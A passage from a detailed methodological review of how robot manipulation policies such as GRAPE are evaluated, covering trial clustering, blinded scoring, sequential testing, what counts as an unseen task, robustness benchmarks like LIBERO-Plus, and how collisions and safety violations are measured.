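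Gläßer and colleagues tested two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch, on randomly assembled IKEA shelves and found that testing in only a few scenes could reverse their ranking. In scenes used for both robots, Spot opened drawers 92.7% of the time and Stretch 58.1%. But Spot scored 65.0% in one small subset of scenes, and Stretch scored 70.7% in another.

Testing both robots in the same scenes removes the effect of difficulty that affects them equally, but not the effect of differences in what each is good at. One simple way to judge whether an improvement would extend to similar tasks is to count each task's gain as one observation.

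By that measure, GRAPE did better than step-wise DPO on 23 of the 30 tasks, tied on six and did worse on one. The average gain is still 11 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 15. This interval is narrower than the 3 to 19 points obtained by treating all trials as independent, although allowing for clustering normally widens an interval.

The interval is narrow because the gains vary surprisingly little from task to task. If the two policies' trials were independent, chance alone would give the difference in successes a standard deviation of about 2.1 across tasks, but the observed figure is 1.0. Matched starting positions could explain this, if some were easy for both policies and others hard for both. Another possible explanation is that the person scoring the trials knew the earlier results and let them influence borderline calls. The published counts are not enough to tell which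 explanation is right, so the wider interval is safer to use.

The 30 tasks aren't fully independent either, because the same milk, salt and corn appear in several of them. But GRAPE outperforms step-wise DPO in every category, so its lead doesn't depend on one object or one kind of task.

### Who runs the trials and who judges them

Someone has to reset the scene, start the robot and decide whether it succeeded. If that person knows which policy is new, they can unintentionally favour it, for example by placing a bottle slightly closer to its usual position or letting a trial run a little longer when the robot is struggling.

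People watching the same trial can disagree about whether the robot succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three of their own team watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the trial as a failure and one as a success. The researchers recommend that someone other than the evaluator write detailed success criteria beforehand. They also recommend that the people who recorded the demonstrations not run the tests, since they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

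A few such decisions could change GRAPE's in-domain result. If one GRAPE success were rescored as a failure and one SFT failure as a success, the gain would fall from 22.5 to 17.5 points and the z-test's p-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.11. Zhang and colleagues set success criteria for each task but do not describe any blinding.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) reports the best-documented blinded comparison. The team ran 1,800 real-robot trials to test whether training a policy on many tasks first makes it better at individual ones. They grouped the trials into bundles, each with one trial of every policy from the same starting state, in random order. Between trials, the operator restored the scene by matching the camera's view to a reference image overlaid on the screen.

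In this design, every policy starts from the same set of states, which allows paired comparisons. A change in lighting during the day affects all the policies about equally. The operator cannot favour a policy because they don't know which one is running.

Operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 trials. Even under these careful conditions, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of the trials they rechecked.

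The Toyota team applied a Bonferroni correction across each set of policies they compared but, as they acknowledge, not across tasks. Even with 200 trials per task in simulation, the broadly trained policies were significantly better on only 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions. Pooling the tasks showed a clear advantage, as it does for GRAPE.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar procedure, the Grouped Blind Ensemble protocol, in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*. They randomly divide the policies into groups, typically of four to eight, and give each policy an alias. For each task, software shuffles all of a group's trials into one queue and selects which policy runs next. The operator runs each trial and records success or failure, and takes a break between groups to avoid fatigue.

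Wang and colleagues say this separates running the robot from judging its success. But in the procedure as written, the same operator does both, so the protection comes from hiding the policy's name. The queue shuffles trials without grouping them by starting state, so unlike the Toyota design, it does not produce matched pairs.

Neither method blinds the operator completely, because a preference-trained policy might move more smoothly than its baseline and an operator could learn to recognise it. Having someone else score videos of only the final scene would help for tasks where the end state decides success.

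### Getting more from scarce robot time

Researchers usually defend small experiments by saying that robot time is scarce, which is reasonable. One experimenter working with Gläßer and colleagues took three days to run about 150 trials. At that pace, comparing two policies on one task would take about two weeks if their success rates were 60% and 70%, because separating those rates requires 712 trials.

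GRAPE ran 1,200 trials across four policies, which is a large number by the field's standards. They were enough for one overall comparison but too few to support separate claims about six categories. GRAPE could have reported the category results as exploratory with no downside.

Sequential tests save time by letting a team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which ordinary tests do not allow. If researchers check an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, their false-positive rate rises to about 14%. The same problem arises when a team finds a p-value of 0.07 and runs another ten trials to see whether it falls.

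*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sequential test called STEP. Evaluators first choose a maximum number of trials and a false-alarm rate, such as 5%. STEP spreads that rate evenly over all the points where testing could stop and works out in advance which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each point. Evaluators can check the results after every pair of trials because the rule already accounts for all the checks.

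STEP saves many trials when one policy is much better than the other. On a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials per policy, or after 23 if the team had allowed for up to 500. When two policies are close, STEP may save no trials. Octo and OpenVLA, the two policies that GRAPE's team fine-tuned as baselines, had success rates of 68% and 76% at putting a carrot on a plate, and STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials each. That 8-point difference is not much smaller than GRAPE's 11-point lead over step-wise DPO.

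Finer measures of performance can also help. A success rate gives zero both to a robot that drops the carrot beside the plate and to one that never moves. In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. Most of the first policy's failures came from missing or dropping the bar. The second picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. The two policies would therefore need different repairs, despite their nearly identical success rates.

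Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After the $n$th pair of trials, it becomes

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\left[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right]$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new policy and the baseline. The weight $\xi_n$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop and declare an improvement when it does.

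For example, with a weight of 0.5 and scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the total grows by a factor of 1.25. Fourteen such pairs in a row would raise it above 20. On existing records of more than 4,500 real-robot trials and 2,000 simulated ones, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success.

Completion times also provide extra information. Arkhangelskiy compared the full distribution of times that policies took to place objects. This distinguished two of three closely matched pairs of policies with 25 to 30 episodes per object. Success within 30 or 60 seconds distinguished none of the pairs with up to 30 episodes per object. The analysis resampled whole episodes because placements within an episode are related.

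However, a finer measure doesn't measure the same thing as a success rate. In those tests, the ACT policy ranked first or third depending on how the analysis summarised its times, because it was quick when it succeeded early but slower overall. A paper that claims higher success from preference alignment still has to show more completed tasks. Partial credit can show that the robot is getting further, which may be useful during development, but a customer may have no use for a partly finished task.

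### One training run per method

The Toyota team state that their intervals apply to individual trained policies and leave out the randomness of training, which extra trials cannot measure.

A training run is a cluster in the same sense as a task or a scene, and a paper that trains each method once has one cluster per method. Suppose results vary across runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently for each method. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of 5.7 points from training alone, and adding GRAPE's trial noise brings the standard error to about 7. GRAPE's 18-point gain over SFT would still be significant (p ≈ 0.01), but its 11-point gain over step-wise DPO would not (p ≈ 0.11). The 4-point figure is an assumption, and one run per method isn't enough to calculate the real value. Some of the training noise may also cancel out,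 since both preference methods fine-tune an SFT policy.

A team could measure the variation between training runs without more robot time for testing by training each method three times and giving each policy 100 of the 300 trials. Under the same assumption, this would cut the standard error of the difference from about 7 points to 5. GRAPE's preference stage uses only 30 real-robot trajectories, in one pass, so repeating the optimisation would take little compute. Repeating the whole stage, including collecting new attempts, would take another 75 trials on the arm for each run.

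## What counts as an unseen task

In papers on preference alignment, an "unseen" task can be anything from a familiar task with a new background to an action the robot has never practised. GRAPE's real-robot tests include both. Of the 26 tasks that Zhang and colleagues call unseen, six repeat an in-domain instruction word for word, such as putting the milk in the white bowl, but change the background or add objects to the table. Only two, both towel-folding, require an action clearly missing from both the demonstrations and the preference data.

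### Kinds of change

The table lists the changes that GRAPE's tests make and the ability that each one is meant to test.

| Change | Example from GRAPE | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Milk into the white bowl, with a different background | Ignore what doesn't matter |
| Object | A Fanta can into the white bowl | Find and grasp something new, using a familiar motion |
| Size or shape | A carrot at half its usual size | Adjust its grasp |
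| Wording | "Place the spoon onto the towel" instead of "put the spoon on the towel" | Recognise the same request |
| Action | Folding a towel | Produce a new sequence of movements |
| Spatial words | The left object onto the left plate | Use the instruction to choose between objects |

Changing a task does not always make it harder. In SIMPLER, the SFT policy put the ordinary carrot on the plate in 30% of trials and the half-size carrot in 38%. The SFT and GRAPE policies both averaged slightly higher on the 15 unseen SIMPLER tasks than on the four in-domain ones, so GRAPE's gain on the unseen tasks is mostly further evidence that it does the familiar tasks better.

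This is clearest for the reworded instructions, which produced the largest relative gain of the three unseen SIMPLER categories. The scenes closely resemble the in-domain ones, and most of the rewording is slight. A policy that had learned the four original tasks and paid little attention to the exact words would score about the same on both versions. On three of the four tasks, GRAPE's scores with the old and new wording differed by at most 4 points. On the fourth, stacking cubes, its score rose from 40% to 60% with the new wording. These results show that rewording did no harm but are weak evidence that preference training improved the policy's understanding of language.

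On the Franka arm, both policies did clearly worse on unseen tasks than on in-domain ones, so the real-robot results behind the 58.20% headline figure are better evidence of generalization than the simulated results.

### Unseen at which stage of training

A policy like GRAPE goes through pretraining, SFT and preference training, and a task can be missing from one stage but present in another.

*OpenVLA* describes a policy pretrained on 970,000 robot episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned it for SIMPLER with 100 demonstrations. A soft-drink can missing from those 100 may well appear somewhere in the 970,000. In that case, preference training might be restoring a skill the policy had before SFT. That would still be useful, but it would not show that the policy can handle an object it has never encountered.

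It is easier to check whether a task is absent from the SFT data, because these datasets are small. GRAPE's real-robot demonstrations included 50 button presses and 50 knock-downs, yet button presses and knock-downs make up five of the seven tasks in its "action generalization" test. Zhang and colleagues explain that they had few objects for the button tasks, so they created unseen scenarios by adding background noise and distracting objects during testing. By that account, the button tasks tested a familiar action in a new scene.

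A claim about preference alignment depends most on the test tasks being absent from the preference data. If the robot practised those tasks during alignment, a higher score does not show that the improvement carries over to tasks it has not practised.

### Overlap between GRAPE's preference data and its tests

GRAPE's real-robot preference data came from 15 tasks: ten pick-and-place, three button-pressing and two knock-down. The action test also has three button-pressing and two knock-down tasks, along with the two towel-folding tasks.

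Because the numbers match, the same tasks may have been used for both training and testing, but the match does not prove it. The demonstrations covered buttons of several colours, and the laboratory may have had only three colours. Even then, the added background objects could have made the test scenes different from the training scenes.

Zhang and colleagues similarly do not name the ten pick-and-place tasks. Only four pick-and-place tasks are in-domain tests, so at least six of the ten came from elsewhere. Those may have used other objects from the demonstrations, or they may be among the test tasks that the paper calls unseen.

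Success rates rose more on towel folding, which was not in the preference data, than on the button and knock-down tasks, which were. Successes rose from 2 to 5 in 20 trials on the two towel tasks (15 percentage points) and from 15 to 20 in 50 trials on the five button and knock-down tasks (10 points). If practice on the test tasks had produced most of the gain, the button and knock-down tasks should have improved more. Both gains are small enough to be chance, so this comparison shows no sign of a benefit from overlap but cannot rule one out. GRAPE's evidence for learning new actions is also limited to three additional successful towel folds.

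The SIMPLER numbers are also unclear. The preference set has 80 trajectories, and Zhang and colleagues say they ran five trials per task, which would imply 16 tasks. Their SIMPLER set-up has only four in-domain tasks, so at least 12 would have to come from the 15 unseen tests, the only other tasks in the paper.

An innocent explanation is that the 80 could be five attempts from each of four starting states on each of four tasks. This fits the notes to their code, where Zhang and colleagues say that the two trajectories in each pair come from the same task and the same starting state. The paper also seems to use "task" loosely in its LIBERO numbers. It reports five trajectories for each sub-task and a total of 20, but the four suites have 40 sub-tasks, which would make 200.

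The published code does not settle the question. To collect preferences in SIMPLER, a user replaces the benchmark's evaluation file with a modified one and runs the usual test. The example commands cover only the four in-domain scenes, which is consistent with preferences having been collected only there. But the instructions give no separate starting arrangements for collecting preferences, so the policy may have practised from some of the arrangements later used to test it. Such an overlap would be a smaller problem, affecting the in-domain gain.

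In the abstract of the first version, Zhang and colleagues said that all code, models and data were available. Hugging Face links two models to the paper but no dataset. The names of the 15 real-robot tasks and the starting states of the 80 simulated trajectories would be enough to show whether the training and test tasks overlap. Without this information, GRAPE's unseen tasks are best understood as tasks that differ from the in-domain tests but may include some that were in the preference data.

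### Tests that change more

Two benchmarks from October 2025 showed how much a high score on standard LIBERO can depend on test scenes that closely match the training data.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the appearance of objects, their starting positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Its new tasks use objects and actions that appear in LIBERO's training data, for example by asking for the bowl instead of the bottle. Each policy had 50 trials per task.

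On the suite with varied goals, OpenVLA succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials on each of the original tasks. Its success rate was 0% when the objects were moved or the task was changed. Changing the objects' appearance or rewording the instruction made little difference. π0's success rate also fell to 0% when the objects were moved, while π0.5's averaged 38%.

The policy that Zhou and colleagues list as OpenVLA may be its successor, OpenVLA-OFT. They report an average of 97% for it on standard LIBERO, which is about 20 points higher than OpenVLA usually scores and almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT scores. This would not change the main finding, but it matters when comparing these results with GRAPE, which starts from the original OpenVLA.

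In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks by changing the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background or the amount of noise in the image. The table shows some of their results, along with one from 2026.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | New camera view | New robot pose | All LIBERO-Plus | Measured by |
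|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 15.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 42.9% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 53.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 55.2% | 31.2% | 68.4% | Fei and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 80.0% | Ma and colleagues |

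UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by 2 points on standard LIBERO and 27 points on LIBERO-Plus. Part of the larger gap arises because OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little when the main camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 10.4% with new camera views.

Fei and colleagues also tested whether policies use the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where every training instruction had asked for the alphabet soup, policies usually went for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the arm followed nearly the same path even after they removed the target object or replaced the instruction with nonsense.

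Fei and colleagues' conclusion that policies tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added distracting content to the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to less than 1%. A policy that ignored the words would not have been affected. These policies more likely link familiar instructions and scenes to memorised movements, and cannot recombine what they have learned when a familiar scene comes with a different request.

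In papers on preference alignment, a gain on reworded instructions is weak evidence of better language understanding unless the same policy also responds correctly when the instruction asks for something different. GRAPE's three language-grounding tasks come closest to testing this.

### How far newer policies have recovered

Policies from 2026 do much better on LIBERO-Plus, though their success rates still fall. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained a policy called ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO data and tested it on all 10,030 variants without further training. Its success rate fell from 96.8% to 80.0%. Lighting and background changes lowered it only slightly, to about 94% to 95%. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, cite overall scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, another recent policy. They also show that a policy can succeed under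 changed conditions but perform the task less well than it did originally. In one trial with a new camera angle, π0.5 dropped the bowl and picked it up again, and the trial still counted as a success.

If a policy has trained on the same kinds of change that a benchmark tests, a high score no longer shows how well it handles new kinds of change. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from varied scenes, produced with the same system that generated the test variants. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, about the same as ABot-M0's, and its score with new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. These gains are good evidence that varied training data works, but changed camera views were a new kind of change for ABot-M0 and not for the fine-tuned policy.

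The apparent recovery also depends on which changes are tested. LIBERO-MOR has 22, including blurred images, a partly blocked view, false readings of the arm's position and delayed actions. Seven policies that succeeded in 79% to 97% of ordinary trials succeeded in only 40% to 63% of altered ones. π0.5 had the highest success rate, 62.7%, but this was well below its score on LIBERO-Plus.

None of these robustness studies tests a policy it describes as preference-aligned. Of the five preference papers compared earlier, only *SmoothVLA* reports LIBERO-Plus results. Its best policy scores 46.2%, well below OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%, though the two scores may not cover the same suites.

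RIPT-VLA provides indirect evidence because its additional reinforcement learning, like preference alignment, trains a policy on its own attempts. It scored about the same as OpenVLA-OFT on both standard LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, so the extra training did not noticeably improve robustness. Preference alignment might do better or worse. Running GRAPE and its SFT baseline on LIBERO-Plus would test this directly, without needing time on a real robot.

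### Four objects are a sample of four

A claim that a policy handles new objects better is about objects in general, so the sample size is the number of objects. GRAPE's real-robot test used four objects: a packet of chips, an item listed only as "K", a juice box and a Fanta can. Each policy had ten trials with each object.

| Object | SFT successes | GRAPE successes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2/10 | 5/10 |
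| "K" | 4/10 | 6/10 |
| Juice box | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Fanta can | 1/10 | 4/10 |

GRAPE did better with all four objects. But if each policy were equally likely to do better with any given object, one or the other would win all four one time in eight. Four objects are therefore too few for a count of wins to be convincing, however many times the robot attempts each one.

The size of the average gain is uncertain for the same reason. The earlier formula for trials clustered by scene also works for trials clustered by object. The table applies it to the gain between two policies, assuming that the true gain has a standard deviation of 15 points across objects and that both policies succeed about half the time.

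| Objects | Trials per object | Total trials per policy | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 13.5 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 11.4 points |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 8.3 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 4.3 points |

With four objects, the standard error cannot fall below 7.5 points, even with unlimited trials. With 400 trials per policy, using 40 objects instead of four cuts the standard error roughly in half.

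GRAPE's simulated test of new objects has more trials but even fewer objects. It uses three soft-drink cans, with 50 trials each. Compared with the SFT policy, GRAPE did 6 points worse with the Coke can, 12 points better with the Pepsi can and 18 points better with the Sprite can. Treating all 150 trials per policy as independent gives a 95% interval for the average gain of about −3 to 19 points. Treating each can as one observation gives an interval of −23 to 39. A claim about new objects should rest on the wider interval, and even that understates the uncertainty, because three similar cans are not a random sample of the objects a robot might have to pick up.

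When objects were moved in LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 averaged 38% success across ten tasks, but it succeeded in at least 88% of trials on three of them and in none on five others. Fifty trials per task are enough to measure each of those rates precisely, but a different choice of ten tasks could have produced a very different average.

LIBERO-Plus spreads its trials much more widely. Ma and colleagues ran each of its 10,030 variants once, which include 950 background textures and 416 kinds of distracting object. All the variants are based on the same 40 tasks, however, so a high score is good evidence that a policy can cope with new surroundings but much weaker evidence that it can do new tasks.

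## How collisions and other safety failures are counted

Zhang and colleagues report that a version of GRAPE trained for safety reduced collision rates by 37.44%. Like their headline gains in success, this figure is an average of relative changes. The safety-trained version still had a collision rate of about 30% on the real robot and 46% in simulation. A version trained only to complete tasks achieved more than half of the same improvement on the real robot. The reported reduction is also hard to interpret because the paper does not define a collision. Later benchmarks define safety failures, and even policies with success rates above 90% have such failures in roughly a fifth to a quarter of trials.

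### What each measure counts

The collision rate is the share of trials with at least one collision, and the collision avoidance rate is the share with none. Neither rate distinguishes a light touch from a hard crash, or a trial with one collision from a trial with ten.

Cumulative safety cost reflects how much went wrong. Each time step has a cost $c$, which is zero if the robot is safe and positive if it is not. Adding up the costs in each trial and averaging over $n$ trials gives

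$$\text{cumulative safety cost}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}c_{i,t}$$

If every unsafe step adds a penalty of 1, a robot that taps a shelf for one step scores 1 and a robot that leans on it for 40 steps scores 40. Researchers choose the penalties, so a score of 5 on one benchmark may mean something different on another.

Contact force, in newtons (N), measures how hard the robot presses at a given moment. Impulse is force added up over time, $J=\int F\,dt$. A force of 200 N for 0.05 seconds and one of 50 N for 0.2 seconds both give an impulse of 10 newton-seconds, but the first is more likely to crack a glass.

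The safe-success rate is the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task without a collision or other safety violation. This invented example, with 100 trials per policy, shows why the rate matters.

| Policy | Clean successes | Successes with a collision | Clean failures | Failures with a collision | Collision rate | Safe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moves | 2 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
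| Fast and careless | 50 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 45% | 50% |
| Careful | 65 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 10% | 65% |

The policy that barely moves has by far the lowest collision rate, but it is useless. The careless policy has the highest overall success rate, 80%, but the careful policy completes more tasks without breaking anything.

A policy can have a lower cumulative cost and still complete fewer trials safely. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) compared several safety methods on a simulated household navigation task. VisionCBF had the lowest cumulative cost, 1.22 per trial, against 13.2 for a policy with no safety training. But it reached the goal without a violation in only 24% of trials, compared with 45% for the policy with no safety training.

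Many papers report success and collisions separately. If $s$ is the success rate and $c$ the collision rate over the same trials, the safe-success rate must lie between

$$\max(0,\;s-c)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(s,\;1-c)$$

In simulation, the safety-trained version of GRAPE succeeded in 37% of trials and had a collision rate of 46%, so the share of trials that succeeded without a collision could be anywhere from 0% to 37%. On the real robot, it succeeded in 54.31% of trials and had a collision rate of 29.84%, which puts that share between 24% and 54%.

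### Rebuilding GRAPE's collision figure

The collision rate fell from 53.33% for the SFT policy to 29.84% for the safety-trained version, GRAPE-Safety, on the real robot, and from 66.50% to 46.00% in simulation. The headline is the mean of the two relative drops:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{53.33-29.84}{53.33}+\frac{66.50-46.00}{66.50}\right)=\frac{44.05\%+30.83\%}{2}=37.44\%$$

The drops were 23.5 and 20.5 percentage points. The abstract of the first version gave a reduction of 44.31%, which is close to the 44.05% drop on the real robot, so it may have left out the smaller drop in simulation.

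The version of GRAPE trained only for task completion had a real-robot collision rate of 38.60%. Without a safety objective, it achieved 14.7 points, or 63%, of the 23.5-percentage-point drop in the collision rate. In simulation, however, most of the drop depended on the safety objective.

The ordinary version may have improved partly because it failed less often, and failed attempts tend to be less safe than successful ones. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found safety violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes across 18,000 simulated trials on other benchmarks. If those shares applied to GRAPE, raising real-robot success from 32% to 50% would by itself lower the violation rate by about 6 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the robots, tasks and definitions differ.

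The number of trials is also unclear. The simulated rates are consistent with 200 trials, which could be 50 on each of the four in-domain tasks. With 200 trials, the 20.5-point drop in simulation would have a simple 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 30 points and would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

The real-robot collision rates are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 trials per policy in their main tests, but 29.84% of 300 is 89.5, which is not a whole number of collisions. The smallest number of trials that gives 29.84% is 124, with 37 collisions, but no whole number of collisions in 124 trials gives the SFT policy's 53.33%. The policies may have had different numbers of trials, or the rates may be some other kind of average.

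The number of trials affects how certain we can be about the part of the drop that came from the safety objective, from 38.60% to 29.84%. With 300 trials per policy, the 95% interval for that 8.8-point difference would be about 1 to 16 points. With 124, it would be about −3 to 21 points, which includes zero, so the safety objective might have made no difference on the real robot.

### What GRAPE-Safety learned to avoid

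GRAPE ranks a policy's own attempts using penalties from short programs written by a language model. For GRAPE-Safety, Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold at which collision penalties start to count. In their published example of moving a grape to a bowl, one program adds a penalty when the gripper comes within 0.1 units of a marked point on an obstacle, and another adds a penalty if the gripper is not above the grape when reaching for it.

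These programs measure the gripper's distance from a few points and do not detect contact, so the robot's forearm or a held object could hit an obstacle without penalty. They are a reasonable way to rank attempts, but a fair test needs a separate measure of actual collisions. The paper does not say whether a person, a sensor or a program detected the collisions in its results.

In the first version, the score from the cost programs is a product of terms of the form $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so it always lies between 0 and 1. With the published weights, a perfect safety record adds only 0.01 to an attempt's total, while success adds 2. A one-unit difference in the policy's log-probability matters as much as a perfect safety record. Safety would therefore rarely decide which attempt GRAPE prefers.

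Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weights so that the terms contribute comparably, but this formula does not match that description. The large drop in simulation suggests that GRAPE-Safety used a different scaling, which another team would need to know to reproduce the method reliably.

The results are evidence against the idea that GRAPE-Safety avoided collisions simply by doing less. It succeeded in 54.31% of real trials, slightly more than ordinary GRAPE's average in the main tests. It took 146 steps on average, compared with 142 for the SFT policy and 132 for ordinary GRAPE, which is consistent with taking longer routes around obstacles.

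### Successful trials that break safety limits

SafeVLA-Bench checks simulated trials for safety problems without changing the tasks. It records up to eight kinds of violation, depending on the task:

- a contact force above 200 N, for the arm against furniture, for a held object against furniture, or for any contact
- moving an object that is not part of the task by more than 5 millimetres
- tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees during transport
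- letting a held object slip down by 2 centimetres
- too much torque in a joint
- the arm touching itself

A trial is counted as safe if the robot breaks none of the rules that apply to the task. The wine-rack task, for example, has no tilt rule, because the robot has to tilt the bottle to insert it.

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies in 800 trials each on LIBERO, and nine policies in 900 trials each on RoboCasa-365, a newer version of the RoboCasa kitchen benchmark. The 15 policies that succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO trials broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of trials. On RoboCasa-365, policies broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of their successful trials.

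In the table, the safe-success rate is the success rate minus the share of trials that succeeded with a violation.

| Policy | Benchmark | Success | Trials with no violation | Successes with a violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 70.2% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 75.2% |
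| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 80.6% |
| π0 | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% |

OpenVLA looks safer than GR00T N1.7 when judged by the number of trials without a violation, but GR00T N1.7 completes more tasks safely. Avoiding violations might matter more to someone choosing a robot for a room full of fragile objects, while someone paying for finished work might prefer to count tasks completed safely.

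Success only weakly predicts safety among policies tested on the same set of tasks. Within sets, Fan and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.34 between the success and safety rankings (1 would mean identical rankings). The most successful policy was also the safest on only two of the five sets.

Violations are also scored by severity. The contact-force score is 0 up to the 200 N limit and rises to 1 at 400 N, so a 260 N contact scores 0.3. Each trial receives the score of its worst violation. On RoboCasa-365, π0 had the fewest successes with a violation but the highest average severity, partly because it failed often and many of its failures were violent.

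### When the count itself is doubtful

Many of these violations would do no harm. A 6-millimetre nudge counts whether the object is a heavy pot or a full wine glass. The 200 N limit comes from a standard for robots that work near people, but the simulated scenes contain no people. The reported rates therefore depend heavily on where the limits are set.

| Limits | Average share of LIBERO trials with a violation | Average share of RoboCasa-365 trials with a violation |
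|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 39.1% | 73.7% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| All limits relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30°, double torque) | 5.1% | 18.2% |

Moderate changes to the limits affected the policies' ranking much less than their violation rates. Claims that one policy is safer than another are therefore more reliable than any particular violation rate. But the safest policy changed on all five sets of tasks when the force limit rose to 500 N, and the margins between leading policies are often small.

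Simulated contact can also produce false alarms. A physics engine calculates forces at separate moments, so the peak force in a brief impact depends partly on how the engine handles contact. On LIBERO, a typical excessive force lasted a single control step, or 0.05 seconds. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for two steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared. A real collision can be just as brief, so the stricter rule probably removed some genuine impacts along with the artefacts. The policies with success rates above 90% still had violations in 10% to 22% of trials.

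On some tasks, a violation may be almost unavoidable. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful trial by every policy broke a rule. On one LIBERO task, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in 89.5% of its successes. Either these tasks require forceful contact, in which case the rule is wrong for them, or every policy has learned to break the rule unnecessarily. A skilled human operator could find out which by trying to complete the tasks without a violation.

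Tasks in which every success involves a safety violation are a particular problem for preference alignment, which needs a better attempt to prefer. The training data can only teach the policy to choose a milder violation or a failure with no violation.

On real robots, measuring whether the arm has moved a nearby object requires external cameras, and a cheap arm may have no usable force sensor. In a small trial on such an arm, Fan and colleagues judged violations from video. The robot completed 26 of 40 tasks, but in four of those successes it dropped the object or let it slip before the intended release. An author labelled each video once, so the judgements were not checked, and the test could not measure force.

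### Preference training with safety labels

Fan and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of preference alignment for safety than GRAPE's. They collected 1,600 trials from π0.5 on LIBERO's spatial suite and built 607 pairs from them. Both trials in a pair started from the same state and completed the task, but only one broke a safety rule. The pairs therefore gave the policy no information about success except through safety.

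They tested every resulting policy on the same 200 trials, using starting states that were not in the training data.

| Training after the base policy | Seeds | Success | Trials with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitation of successes, safe or not | 1 | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitation of safe successes | 1 | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitation of safe successes, focused on the two worst tasks | 1 | 99.5% | 88.0% |
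| Preference training, pairs drawn uniformly | 1 | 98.5% | 87.5% |
| Preference training, pairs balanced across tasks | 3 | 98.7% | 90.8% |

The balanced version reduced the violation rate from 15.0% to 9.2%. The relative drop of 39% is close to GRAPE's headline figure, but the absolute drop is only 5.8 percentage points.

The three seeds scored 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. All beat the base policy, but with so few seeds, a simple 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −2 to 14 points, even if the base policy's score is treated as exact. The focused imitation policy scored 88.0%, half a point below the weakest seed. Preference training probably helped more than imitation, but one imitation run is not enough to be confident.

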